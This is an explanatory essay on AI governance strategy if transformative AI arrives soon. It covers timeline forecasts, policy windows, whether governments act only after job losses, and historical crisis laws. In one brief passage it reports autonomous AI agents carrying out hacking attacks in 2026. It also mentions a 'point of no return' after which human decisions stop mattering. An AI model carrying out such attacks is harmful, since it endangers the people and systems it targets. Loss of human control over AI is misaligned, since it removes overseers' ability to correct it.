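# AI governance strategy if transformative AI arrives soon

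## What short timelines are and why the order of events matters

AI governance covers the laws, public institutions, company policies and international agreements through which societies steer the development and use of AI. Most of it moves at the ordinary pace of politics, in which legislatures take years to pass a law and then give agencies and firms more years to prepare for it. Some forecasters now expect AI to transform the economy in less time than that. Many people who agree also doubt that governments will do anything substantial until many voters lose their jobs. Anyone who holds both beliefs has to decide what to do about AI policy now, knowing that political support may arrive late and all at once.

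Transformative AI means AI that changes the economy and society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. A system that could do most office work would not qualify while firms were slow to adopt it. A "timeline" is a forecast of when AI will reach some milestone, though people often don't say which one. Someone with short timelines believes that transformative AI will probably arrive within about five years. *Quickly, There's No Time*, by the commentator thezvi, lists several possible milestones, including a system with particular capabilities, AI taking over AI research, and a "point of no return" after which human decisions no longer change the outcome. A law could come too late for the arrival of a system with particular capabilities but still take effect before the point of no return.

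### Why a timeline is a spread of probability

A timeline forecast spreads probability over many years, though forecasters often quote only one. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, forecast the arrival of an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. With Halstead's settings, the group's model gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. Halstead thought this too confident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%. Summarizing his view as "before 2030" would leave out the one-in-five chance he gives to an arrival after the start of 2035.

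Probability distributions for when an AI milestone will arrive have a long tail of later dates, because it could arrive decades from now but not before today. The most likely year is usually before the median, the date by which the forecaster sees a 50% chance of arrival, and the mean is after it. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project also attribute the long tail to their expectation that growth in computing power and human research labour will slow in later years.

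A plan therefore has to work across the whole range of timelines. thezvi rejects any plan that works only if the crucial events happen after 2027, and any plan that counts on them happening in 2027 and has no fallback if progress takes longer.

### Forecasts in late 2026

Policy writers often cite forecasts from three groups, and each group forecasts a different event. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts two milestones beyond the Automated Coder. The first, the Superhuman AI Researcher, is reached when a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. The second, Top-Expert-Dominating AI, is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks and could automate all white-collar work.

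The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports on a standing panel of AI specialists and "superforecasters", people with strong records of predicting world events. The Institute asked when more than half of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. Its definition requires a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

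Metaculus, a public forecasting platform, has one question about a "weakly general" AI system and another, with stricter criteria, about the first "general" one. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* reproduces the stricter criteria. They require a single unified system that can, among other things, reliably pass a two-hour conversation test by text, image and audio in which judges try to expose it as a machine.

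| Forecaster | When | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | 10 November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely during 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | 10 November 2026 | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | 35–65% before 2028, depending on the author |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | Panel majority agrees that AGI exists | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2050 (25% by 2039, 75% by 2065) |
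| Metaculus | Late October 2026 | Weakly general AI | Median September 2027 (range September 2026 to November 2029) |
| Metaculus | Late October 2026 | First general AI | Median November 2030 (range March 2028 to October 2036) |

These events are all capabilities, whereas transformative AI is defined by its effect on society. The closest forecast of that effect comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which also asked its panel how large AI's impact on society would be by 2040. On average, the experts gave a 24% chance that AI would rank as a "technology of the millennium", comparable to agriculture, and an 11% chance that it would rank higher still. If "transformative" roughly means those two levels, the panel's answers imply about a one in three chance of transformative AI by 2040.

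The wording of a question alone can move a forecast by decades. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, the research group AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in December 2024 and analysed 1,580 replies. Respondents saw an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When asked when AI could automate every occupation, they gave a date of 2098. AI Impacts could not clearly explain the 56-year gap.

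Different definitions explain at most part of the gap between the table's first three rows, and the rest is disagreement about how fast AI will progress. Beating top experts at virtually everything is harder than beating a 90th-percentile professional at 90% of tasks, yet Lifland and colleagues expect it much sooner. The Institute's extra conditions (a commercial product, a cost ceiling, agreement among panellists) might add some years to its forecast.

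The panel's median of 2050 applies only if AGI arrives this century, so its experts are more doubtful than the year suggests. Accounting for the chance that it doesn't gives roughly a 20% probability of AGI by 2039 and 40% by 2050. The panel may also underestimate how fast AI is progressing. It expected that by the end of 2026 the best AI would complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute itself notes that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most, while AI experts came closer but still underestimated it.

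The earliest dates in the table rely on a single document, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports the main result, that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models have risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI. Lifland and colleagues translate this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. In August, even their most aggressive model had given a speed-up of that size less than a 4% chance by November. Most of the simple extrapolations they then tried put the Superhuman AI Researcher between mid-2027 and mid-2028. One assumes that progress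 continues at its recent rate, with no further acceleration from automation, and still gives a date before the end of 2027.

This relies heavily on one company's figures, most of which outsiders cannot check. METR disclosed that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of the redacted material could plausibly be read in more than one way. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses records of AI use inside OpenAI and Google, where the work is messier than a benchmark. Between June and October, the length of task that AI could complete at OpenAI with 80% success grew far more slowly than the influential forecasts imply. thezvi accepts the general direction of the November update but still puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

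Forecasters have also revised their dates in both directions. FutureSearch records that Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their AGI dates later during 2025 and earlier again in early 2026. By April, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Metaculus medians moved later before METR published its November assessment of research at Anthropic. The median for weakly general AI was June 2028 in a Metaculus listing from June 2026, nine months later than the October median. The median for the first general system moved from November 2030 in October to April 2033 in February, according to a copy preserved by the Longterm Wiki. This evidence supports treating arrival before 2030 as a serious possibility, but not planning for 2027 alone.

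The shortest forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, which matters a great deal for policy because effective regulation would push their dates back. Lifland and colleagues make this assumption, and since August the AI Futures Project has stated that it forecasts the fastest technically feasible pace. Its dates therefore estimate how much time remains if nobody intervenes.

### How policy windows open

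When governments act is a separate question from when the technology arrives. The best-known account of when governments act comes from the American political scientist John Kingdon, who studied how issues reach the agenda in Washington. He described three largely independent "streams". In the problem stream, people come to regard some condition as a problem that government should solve, often because a statistic worsens or a disaster draws attention to it. In the policy stream, specialists in agencies, universities, think tanks and congressional offices draft and criticise proposals, dropping those that look unworkable or unacceptable. The political stream consists of the national mood, elections, changes of office-holders and pressure from organised interests.

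A proposal can sit in the policy stream for years while politicians have no reason to take it up. A policy window is the period when the three streams meet and a major change becomes possible. Someone has to connect the streams by presenting the proposal as the answer to a current problem that politicians now want to solve. gabsherm's *The Pre-Positioning Problem* draws from Kingdon the lesson that windows are brief, hard to predict, and favour groups with proposals and relationships already in place. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, for instance, surveillance proposals that had lacked political support became the core of the PATRIOT Act within weeks.

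This account fits less well if timelines are short. In most fields, advocates who lose can regroup and wait for the next window, because the risk stays about the same in the meantime. gabsherm expects only a handful of windows for AI over the next few years, so missing one could have much worse consequences than delay.

Whether a window opens may depend on salience, which is how much voters and politicians care about an issue compared with other issues. Salience differs from opinion, since a voter may favour strict rules for AI when a pollster asks and still choose a candidate on prices or immigration. A warning shot is a visible but less than catastrophic harm from AI that might move governments to act. It also may not. After autonomous AI agents carried out several hacking attacks in 2026, Anthropic's chief executive called for a voluntary worldwide slowdown, and President Trump disagreed,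 as The Indian Express reported. Job displacement is the loss of jobs, or of openings for new workers, because AI does the work. The definition includes openings because a firm can stop hiring without dismissing anyone, which attracts less notice than layoffs.

### Which comes first

The right strategy depends on the order of four events: public alarm, binding law, mass job loss and transformative AI. Suppose job losses come first and AI improves fairly slowly. Angry voters then create an opportunity to legislate before transformative AI arrives, and advocates who spent the years before that developing good proposals have lost little by waiting.

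If an AI company automates its own research first, a Superhuman AI Researcher would replace the research staff of a few firms, too few people to show up in national unemployment figures. The public may not even see the technology. The Indian Express notes that the systems behind Anthropic's acceleration were unreleased internal models. A government that waits for unemployment to rise (by two percentage points, in one version of the argument) would therefore act after the most consequential step.

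How far after depends on the interval between automating AI development and automating everything else, and even forecasters with short timelines are very unsure how long that will be. In August, Halstead adjusted how the AI Futures Project's model treats the interval between an Automated Coder and Top-Expert-Dominating AI. He drew its maximum length at random from two years, five years, ten years and no limit, and in a quarter of cases he also set a minimum of six months. Ten years would allow several rounds of legislation, while six months would allow perhaps one emergency measure. The pace of job loss after AGI is no clearer. Only 28 Metaculus forecasters have estimated the share of the US population in work five years after AGI, and their median is about 40%, with a range of 18% to 56%.

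Public concern may not grow as fast as the technology advances, either. When the AI Futures Project compared events with *AI 2027*, its 2025 scenario of very rapid progress, it judged that AI had advanced at roughly 70–90% of the scenario's speed. The scenario's largest error was on public salience, which did not rise at all in the survey chosen to measure it. The forecasters believe that people do care more about AI than they did a year earlier, and that the survey may be a poor measure. If the survey is right, though, AI can advance at close to the scenario's speed while public attention hardly changes.

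People who take short timelines seriously have proposed five responses, and each suits some orders of events better than others. The first is to prepare for a crisis by drafting, testing and circulating proposals now, so that they are ready when alarm or job loss creates an opportunity to adopt them. The second is to pass binding rules before any crisis, because a crisis may come too late to help. The third is to change how much attention the public pays to AI, either raising it to create that opportunity sooner or keeping it low so that specialists can make progress without a partisan fight. The fourth is to build government capacity, meaning the staff, expertise, information and legal powers to act competently, which governments would need whichever event came first. The fifth is to change how AI companies themselves behave, which appeals most to people who expect transformative AI to arrive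 before any binding law.

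## The claim that governments will act only after large job losses

The claim that governments will act on AI only after large job losses has three versions, each with different implications for advocates. In the strictest version, governments will do nothing until many people have lost their jobs, so lobbying for a law today would be a waste of effort. In a more moderate version, early laws are possible but will be weak, so advocates might seek what can pass now and save ambitious proposals for later. The mildest version is only that government action will peak after job losses. Someone could accept that and still have good reasons to push for strong laws immediately.

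Taken literally, the claim is already false, because American states passed laws on AI before AI had any clear effect on employment. Most of the disagreement is about strong measures. *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*, a May 2026 essay by the Stanford political economist Andrew Hall, makes the fullest case that these will come only after workers are displaced. Hall writes about the United States and focuses on economic policy, such as taxes, benefits and limits on automation. His argument applies less directly to rules on dangerous AI capabilities, which officials might adopt without pressure from a mass movement.

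### Anxiety without backlash

Hall accepts that Americans are anxious about AI but denies that this is a backlash, which he defines as hostile opinion combined with concrete demands for punitive policies. He told Gilson (2026), in *A 'Radical' Lab Races to Study AI's Impact on Democracy*, that a backlash also needs an organised mass political effort. Once AI is actually displacing workers, he expects voters to demand bans on AI in particular sectors, a right for workers to refuse automation, much higher taxes, and perhaps government intervention in how the largest AI companies are structured.

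Hall attributes the delay to bargaining power. He argues that people win lasting economic settlements by organising and making demands, and that the workers whom AI might displace have not yet done so. Franklin Roosevelt's advisers designed the New Deal while populist movements and strikers threatened something more radical. Hall therefore expects little from the settlements that AI companies have offered in advance. OpenAI has suggested a 32-hour week without loss of pay and a public wealth fund, and Anthropic has raised the idea of taxing computing power. He thinks displaced workers would ask for more or reject such offers as illegitimate.

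Hall's polling evidence shows that voters dislike AI but don't treat it as a priority. AI ranked 29th of 39 issues in importance in January 2026, although it had risen more than any other over the previous year, according to Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026). The same firm's *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, & Pollution* (2026) put it 30th of 40 in March. When Fox News asked registered voters in April to name the country's most important issue in their own words, 26% named inflation and 17% the economy generally, according to its *Economic gloom, Trump ratings signal tough GOP midterm path*. Hall notes that only 1% of answers fell into the "Other" category, so AI can't have been the top concern of more than 1%. Yet 56% of voters thought AI hurt American job creation and 21% thought it helped, according to Fox News' *Voters see AI as a risk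 to privacy and paychecks*.

Hall also used AI coding agents to collect state bills on AI from the previous three years. Most dealt with specific, immediate problems, especially child safety and schools. The bills on work mainly limited how employers could use AI to monitor staff or make hiring and firing decisions. He found no state or federal bill that proposed populist measures in anticipation of mass job displacement.

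This is good evidence that no labour backlash existed in May 2026. It is weaker evidence that strong laws need one, because governments often legislate on issues that few voters put first. Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds* concluded from Blue Rose's polling that AI mattered more to voters than guns, climate change or abortion. Legislatures have passed far-reaching and bitterly contested laws on all three. A low rank may mean only that AI will not decide many votes, in which case organised groups and committed legislators could still get laws passed.

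The Blue Rose figures also come from an interested party. *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), from the technology-policy think tank ITIF, calls the survey a Democratic messaging document and notes that its last slide identifies the rhetoric that most increases support for Democrats. This objection gives some reason to doubt the survey's figures on worry. In March, 56% of respondents were concerned that they or a relative would lose a job to AI within a year, but only 52% were concerned about losing a job for any reason, a risk that includes the first, so mentioning AI seems to have raised worry. The objection gives less reason to doubt the ranking, because a firm promoting AI as a campaign issue had no motive to place it 29th.

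The slide that ITIF criticises weakens Hall's argument. Blue Rose tested more than a thousand campaign-style videos and found that populist messages about AI raised support for Democrats more than messages on other topics did. One script promised a new job to anyone who lost theirs to AI, with income protection up to $250,000, all paid for by corporations and billionaires. Candidates who believe these results have a reason to make sweeping promises before the job losses happen.

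Opposition to data centres is harder still to reconcile with Hall's view. A moratorium on building them is a concrete and punitive demand, so it fits his own definition of backlash. Hall discounts this because data centres are only one part of AI and because much of the opposition may resemble the local resistance that any large construction project provokes. Saunders's *AIPolitics 15*, a reply to Hall, agrees that the labour backlash has not arrived but argues that a cultural and political one has. By August, Semafor's *The year tech started losing* was pointing to commentary on why the opposition to data centres had surprised both parties. Voters made this demand without mass unemployment, though halting construction is a blunt way to influence what AI companies build or how employers use AI.

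### How job losses would change votes

Hall predicts that a real backlash will start if unemployment rises by at least two percentage points and the public has a clear story that AI is to blame. He calls the figure "obviously arbitrary" and says he is speculating. He reasons from recent estimates suggesting that the president's party loses about one percentage point of the vote when unemployment rises by one point. With a two-point rise before the 2028 election, the Republican candidate would lose about two points, which Hall says would have been enough to defeat Trump in 2024. If the Democrats gained all of those votes, the margin between the parties would move by four points. Hall thinks a rise of five or six points, like that of the Great Recession, would very likely lead to a complete Republican defeat.

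This arithmetic explains why politicians would fear a two-point rise, but not why a backlash would begin there. Half a point can decide a close election, so the same reasoning would support a lower threshold. The second condition may matter more. If voters blamed tariffs, interest rates or the president for rising unemployment, the governing party could lose badly without anyone demanding new rules for AI.

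Hall also warns that the estimates come from periods when unemployment rose as the economy shrank. In his "jobless prosperity" scenario, people lose work while output grows quickly. *Do Democrats benefit from high unemployment* (2016), a student thesis that reviews the research, reports that scholars have often found that growth in income or GDP influences voters more than unemployment does. On that evidence, a boom might considerably reduce the number of votes a president loses when people lose their jobs. Hall instead expects people shut out of a boom to be angrier than people in a shared recession. He acknowledges that modern American history offers no precedent on this scale. The closest, the loss of manufacturing jobs to Chinese imports, was much smaller.

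Scholars also disagree about which party unemployment hurts. *Local Unemployment and Voting for President* describes two explanations. Voters may trust Democrats more on unemployment and turn to them when it rises, or they may punish whichever party holds the presidency. Both explanations would predict Republican losses in 2028, because a Republican is president. Under a Democratic president they would predict opposite effects, and a one-for-one estimate would be a poor guide to how frightened the government would be.

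Job losses could influence many more voters than those who lose their jobs. Hall attributes this observation to the economist George Stigler, who wrote about economic conditions and national elections in 1973. Stigler is an awkward source for it because the abstract of *Comments on Stigler's Paper* (1973), a response in the same journal, describes his paper as "debunking" the effects of economic conditions on American elections.

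*Mecro-Economic Voting* (Ansolabehere, Meredith and Snowberg, 2014) provides better support. It proposes that voters judge the national economy partly from the circumstances of people like themselves. Survey respondents' numerical estimates of the unemployment rate varied with the economic conditions of people like them, and were correlated with how they voted. State unemployment was also correlated with voters' opinions of the national economy and with their support for the president. These are correlations, but they make it plausible that someone with a secure job would react when neighbours are laid off or an adult child can't find a first job.

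If voters do judge this way, a national threshold is the wrong measure. Job losses concentrated in a few cities and occupations could cause intense anger there while barely moving the national unemployment rate, and voters elsewhere might hardly notice. The rate also leaves out people who have stopped looking for work. Hall cites a Forecasting Research Institute survey of economists on AI's effects. Even in a scenario of rapid AI progress, they expected unemployment of only 6% in both 2030 and 2050, compared with about 5% in their overall forecasts. They expected a larger change in the share of adults who work or look for work, with forecasts for 2050 under rapid progress ranging from roughly 45% to 65%. If they are right, AI could transform the economy without producing Hall's two-point rise in unemployment.

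Saunders draws a related difficulty from the economist Alex Imas. As AI makes many goods cheaper, people may spend more on care, mentoring and other services where they value having a human provider, and those sectors may hire much of the displaced workforce. Mass unemployment might then never happen, and people might never demand a new economic settlement. If governments will take strong action only after mass unemployment, they might never take it.

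### Whether speed decides the response

Some people in online AI safety discussions argue that how governments respond depends on how quickly job losses spread beyond office work. If automation spreads from white-collar jobs to the rest of the economy within about a year, they expect it to threaten nearly everyone at once and governments to respond forcefully. If the spread takes five to ten years, they expect the parties to divide, because Democratic voters would lose their jobs first and demand regulation, while Republican voters would benefit for a time from better-paid work and oppose regulation. On this view, advocates should spend more time drafting policy than persuading the public, because opinion will hardly move until automation happens.

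Congressional elections are two years apart, which complicates the prediction about fast displacement. Job losses could spread through the economy before voters could punish anyone, in which case strong action would depend on sitting politicians who foresaw the punishment. Governments acting quickly would also tend to choose whatever policy was readily available. Hall fears that sudden public anger would bring moratoria, blunt bans and punitive taxes because nobody had prepared anything better.

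Fortune (2025) compares slow job displacement to free trade. Economists, executives and investors promised long-run gains from trade, but millions of voters concluded that they had lost out, and these voters' anger eventually disrupted national politics. Slow displacement can therefore lead to more than partisan deadlock, though the political reaction may come too late for many of the people affected.

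Hall's evidence, which predates any mass job displacement, partly supports the prediction that the two parties will split. Voters in both parties favour regulating AI when pollsters ask in general terms, but Democrats want more intervention than Republicans when the questions are specific. In state legislatures, Democratic bills on work mostly restrict surveillance and automated decisions, while Republican bills focus on collecting data, reporting effects on jobs and planning for the workforce.

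Republican voters are less hostile to intervention than this might suggest. Blue Rose asked whether government should put helping displaced workers first, even if that limited technology companies' profits, or put innovation first, even if companies eliminated American jobs. Trump voters chose the workers by 50% to 24%. In Fox News' April poll, 51% of voters preferred the Democrats to handle AI and 46% the Republicans, a difference within the margin of error. The parties' voters do differ in how much they care about AI. Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026) found in October that 54% of Democratic voters and 34% of Republican voters called AI very important to their vote. Large job losses had not happened by then, so the gap can't be explained by which party's voters lost work first.

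### Which voters would lose their jobs first

The expectation that Democrats will suffer first is based on studies of which tasks AI can do. Hall cites Anthropic's data on how its models are used, in which computer programmers, customer service representatives and data entry workers are among the most exposed occupations, while cooks, mechanics and bartenders have almost no exposure. Use is also heaviest in places with many knowledge workers. Alex Karp, the chief executive of the software company Palantir, has said that AI weakens the economic position of humanities-trained, largely Democratic voters and strengthens that of working-class voters with vocational training.

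Exposure does not measure job loss. In *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, Imas and Shukla point out that the best-known study counted a task as exposed if a language model could at least halve the time it took. A worker whose tasks take half as long may become more valuable to an employer. Whether the job survives depends on how its tasks fit together and on whether customers buy more of the product when its price falls.

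Their argument uses a model by the economists Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb, in which a job consists of several tasks and one bad result spoils the whole product. Output is therefore the quality of each task multiplied together. Suppose a worker divides the day equally among *n* tasks and reaches quality *q* on each, so that output is *q*ⁿ. The firm then automates *k* of the tasks with a machine of quality *θ*. The worker has more time for each remaining task, and the model assumes that quality rises in proportion to time. Output increases if:

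*θ* > *q* × ((*n* − *k*)/*n*)^((*n* − *k*)/*k*)

If a management consultant has eight tasks and their firm automates two, the formula gives a threshold of about 0.42*q*, so output rises if the machine does those two tasks more than about 42% as well as the consultant did. The consultant makes up the difference by doing the other six better, and their wage will typically rise too.

Automating a task saves a firm much more when it is the only one the worker still does. Imas and Shukla imagine that automating a task costs $10 million. A firm that spends this on one task out of twenty still needs the worker for the other nineteen, while automating the last remaining task saves the whole wage. Employers therefore have the strongest reason to automate jobs with few tasks, and Imas and Shukla worry most about trucking and warehousing. About three million Americans drive trucks for a living, and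 a long-haul driver's work is mostly moving the truck safely from one place to another. Voters without a college degree lean Republican, so an early wave of automation in these industries would reverse the order that the polarisation argument assumes.

Office workers could still lose their jobs under this model. If each consultant does far more work and clients don't want much more consulting, firms will need fewer consultants. Economic Innovation Group's *The Last Ten Per Cent* notes that firms may also adopt several tools together instead of automating one task at a time, and may rearrange the remaining human work. *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, a theoretical paper, finds that automation splits a job when the machine has standardised interfaces, so the bundle of tasks that protects a worker today may not last. A reader commenting on Imas and Shukla's essay added that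 such jobs could disappear abruptly, with workers becoming more valuable as each task is automated, until the last task is automated too.

Automating truck driving also depends on a different technology from the language models now doing office work, and that technology has its own obstacles. Programmers and customer service staff may well lose jobs first. But the evidence is too uncertain to build a strategy on the assumption that Democrats will lose jobs years before Republicans do, especially if voters also respond to job losses among relatives and neighbours.

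### Policies built before a disruption

Hall supports his view by claiming that no major American economic policy of the modern era was built in advance of the disruption it was meant to address. Taken literally, this is wrong. The GI Bill was a major economic policy, and Congress passed it in June 1944, more than a year before the Second World War ended. Its sponsors feared that millions of returning servicemen would bring back the unemployment of the 1930s. The law gave veterans money for education, guaranteed their home loans, and offered up to a year of unemployment payments.

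The GI Bill still fits part of Hall's account, because although Congress acted before the disruption it expected, it remembered an earlier one and was helping people who were already organised. Politicians had seen mass unemployment during the Depression, and in 1932 thousands of unemployed First World War veterans had marched on Washington to demand early payment of a promised bonus. The American Legion, a large veterans' organisation, drafted much of the bill and campaigned for it.

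Trade Adjustment Assistance is an example of early action that achieved much less. The Trade Expansion Act of 1962 let President Kennedy negotiate large tariff cuts and offered cash payments and retraining to workers who lost their jobs to the resulting imports. Congress created the programme before the tariff cuts took place, partly to win labour's support for them. But workers had to show that tariff concessions were the main cause of the imports that had harmed them, and the government approved no worker's petition until 1969. Congress loosened the rules in 1974.

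That record matters for AI because Anthropic has proposed an Automation Adjustment Assistance programme on the same model. A displaced worker might have to prove that AI eliminated the job, rather than a weak market or a change of management. Hall wants better measurement of AI's effects and commitments that take effect only when job losses occur, but both would face the same difficulty in establishing whether AI was the cause.

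Congress could act early in 1944 and 1962 partly because it knew what was coming. Servicemen would return when the war ended, and the tariff cuts were the government's own decision. Forecasts for AI differ by decades, and the workers it may displace have no equivalent of the American Legion to lobby for them. Politicians may still act before the job losses occur. In *AI & Jobs*, Leicht describes political momentum building for a platform that does not yet exist, with both Barack Obama and Steve Bannon predicting that AI job loss will become a major political issue. He expects legislators who want their names on bills early to start looking for policies to put in them.

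## Preparing proposals for a political crisis

The main argument for drafting ambitious proposals before they have any chance of passing is that legislators need policies within weeks of a crisis. In a strong version of this argument, gabsherm claims that existing drafts and trusted people determine almost everything in a crisis law. If this is right, drafting is worthwhile even if governments will act only after large job losses, and a proposal that Congress ignores for years can still succeed.

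### Four laws that followed a shock

gabsherm's evidence is three American laws: the bank rescue of 2008, the PATRIOT Act of 2001, and a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks. People who write about warning shots also cite the National Defense Education Act of 1958, which followed the Soviet launch of Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. In all four cases somebody had done relevant work beforehand, but the time from shock to law ranged from 18 days to 15 months.

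| Law | Shock | What existed beforehand | From shock to law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency Economic Stabilization Act (2008) | Bankruptcy of Lehman Brothers | A Treasury memo listing four options | 18 days |
| PATRIOT Act (2001) | September 11 attacks | Requests for wider surveillance powers from the 1990s | 45 days |
| National Defense Education Act (1958) | Launch of Sputnik | Student-aid bills from members of Congress | 11 months |
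| Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (2022) | Discovery of the SolarWinds hack | A commission's legislative proposal | 15 months |

The bank rescue is the best documented, because several of the officials involved wrote accounts of it. When Henry Paulson became Treasury secretary in 2006, he told his staff to prepare for a financial shock. After the investment bank Bear Stearns collapsed in March 2008, two officials wrote what colleagues called the "Break the Glass" memo. Swagel (2009), one of the two, lists its four options in *The Financial Crisis*: buy banks' bad mortgage assets, insure those assets, invest directly in the banks, or refinance risky mortgages with a government guarantee. The memo described a fund of $500 billion. Treasury officials did not take it to Congress, because they saw no prospect of approval while the economy was still growing. Jester, Nason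 and Norton (2018) recall in *Bank Capital, Phase 1* that officials also worried that asking for emergency powers and failing to get them might set off the collapse they hoped to prevent.

gabsherm says that the Treasury drafted its three-page bill months before the crisis, but this confuses the bill with the memo. Swagel's chronology has officials working through their options again two days after Lehman's bankruptcy on September 15, and sending Congress the three pages on September 20. The bill asked for $700 billion and put the secretary's decisions beyond review by any court, which caused an uproar. Swagel concedes that sending so sparse a document was a mistake. The House rejected an expanded version by 228 votes to 205 on September 29, the stock market fell almost 9% that day, and the House approved an amended bill by 263 to 171 on October 3.

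The Treasury then dropped the plan it had asked Congress to fund. Paulson had wanted to buy bad mortgage assets through auctions, but there were more than 20,000 mortgage securities to price, and his staff learned that they probably could not hold even small test auctions before December. On October 14 the Treasury announced that it would invest $250 billion directly in banks, another of the options in the memo. It could do this because the law defined a "troubled asset" very broadly. Swagel doubts that Congress would have approved direct investment if Paulson had asked for it openly. Although officials had no finished bill, the preparation helped, mainly because they had already thought through several options and could switch when the auctions proved too slow.

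The rescue was better policy than its reputation suggests. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) first expected the Troubled Asset Relief Program, which the law created, to cost $356 billion, according to HousingWire's *COP and Treasury spar over TARP's final verdict*. CBO's *Final Report on the Troubled Asset Relief Program* puts the cost at $31 billion. Most of that came from preventing foreclosures and from helping the insurer AIG and the car industry, while the programme's other dealings with financial institutions made money, according to CBO's *Report on the Troubled Asset Relief Program* (2020). The panel that Congress set up to oversee the programme accepted that the country had avoided a second Great Depression but gave the Treasury few compliments. To win the votes, Paulson and the chairman of the Federal Reserve had to tell Congress that the economy was close to collapse. Swagel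 believes that this helped to frighten households and firms into cutting their spending, a harm that no budget estimate includes.

The law on cyberattacks, CIRCIA, is closer to what AI policy groups have in mind, because it began with a published report. The Cyberspace Solarium Commission (2020), which Congress had created and which included sitting legislators, published its recommendations in March 2020 with draft legislation. Nine months later, the public learned that hackers had entered federal agencies through software made by SolarWinds. A ransomware attack then shut down the Colonial Pipeline, a major fuel supplier to the East Coast, in 2021. Congress passed CIRCIA in March 2022.

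More than four years after it passed, CIRCIA had still not changed what companies must do. The law requires operators of critical infrastructure to report serious incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24, but only once the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, has issued a detailed rule. Congress gave CISA until March 2024 to propose the rule and 18 months after that to finish it, according to the law firm Wiley's *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026). CISA sent the final rule to the White House only in October 2026, and MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026) reported that it was still under review on November 11. The rule is expected to take effect in early 2027, almost seven years after the commission's report, according to National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026), so it is too early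 to judge whether it is good policy.

The commission's other recommendations have a mixed record too. gabsherm says that governments implemented roughly 80% of them over five years. The successor body's *2025 Annual Report on Implementation* (Ma, 2025) found that about 35% of the original 82 were fully implemented, 34% were close, and 17% were on track, so the total reaches 80% only if unfinished work is counted. *U.S. Cybersecurity Progress Stalls* (HSToday, 2025) reports that the fully implemented share had been 48% a year earlier, and that nearly a quarter of the completed recommendations had since lost that status.

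The PATRIOT Act fits gabsherm's account well. The Clinton administration asked for wider wiretapping powers after the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, but Congress left them out of the antiterrorism law it passed in 1996. After September 11, the Justice Department sent Congress a package of proposals within about a week, and President Bush signed the law on October 26. But the government later used one section to justify collecting records of most Americans' phone calls. In 2014 a federal oversight board reported that it could not identify a single threat to the United States in which this programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome of an investigation, and Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015. The prepared proposals came from agencies that wanted more power, and the emergency removed most of the scrutiny that had stopped them before.

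The education act had the best results of the four. Two Alabama Democrats, Representative Carl Elliott and Senator Lister Hill, had wanted federal aid for students long before Sputnik went into orbit in October 1957. Disputes over segregation and church schools had repeatedly blocked federal money for education. Sputnik let supporters present student aid as a matter of national defence, and President Eisenhower signed the act in September 1958. It paid for low-interest student loans, graduate fellowships and better teaching of science, mathematics and languages. The loan programme, later renamed, lasted until 2017. The act also made recipients swear that they did not support overthrowing the government, a requirement that Congress repealed in 1962.

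A shock could lead governments to speed up AI development instead of becoming more cautious. After Sputnik, Americans concluded that they were losing a technological race and spent heavily to win it. By 1959, the National Science Foundation's budget was about three times its level before the launch. An AI shock involving China could similarly strengthen the people who want to develop AI faster, who also have proposals ready.

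### What these cases leave out

All four cases were chosen because a law passed, so they overstate the chance that a shock and a prepared proposal will produce one. A fair estimate would count every comparable shock, including those after which the proposal failed. In December 2012 a gunman murdered 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut. Proposals to extend background checks on gun buyers had existed for years and were popular, yet in April 2013 a bill to do so won only 54 of the 60 votes it needed in the Senate. Congress also refused proposed wiretapping powers after the Oklahoma City bombing and granted them only after a much larger attack.

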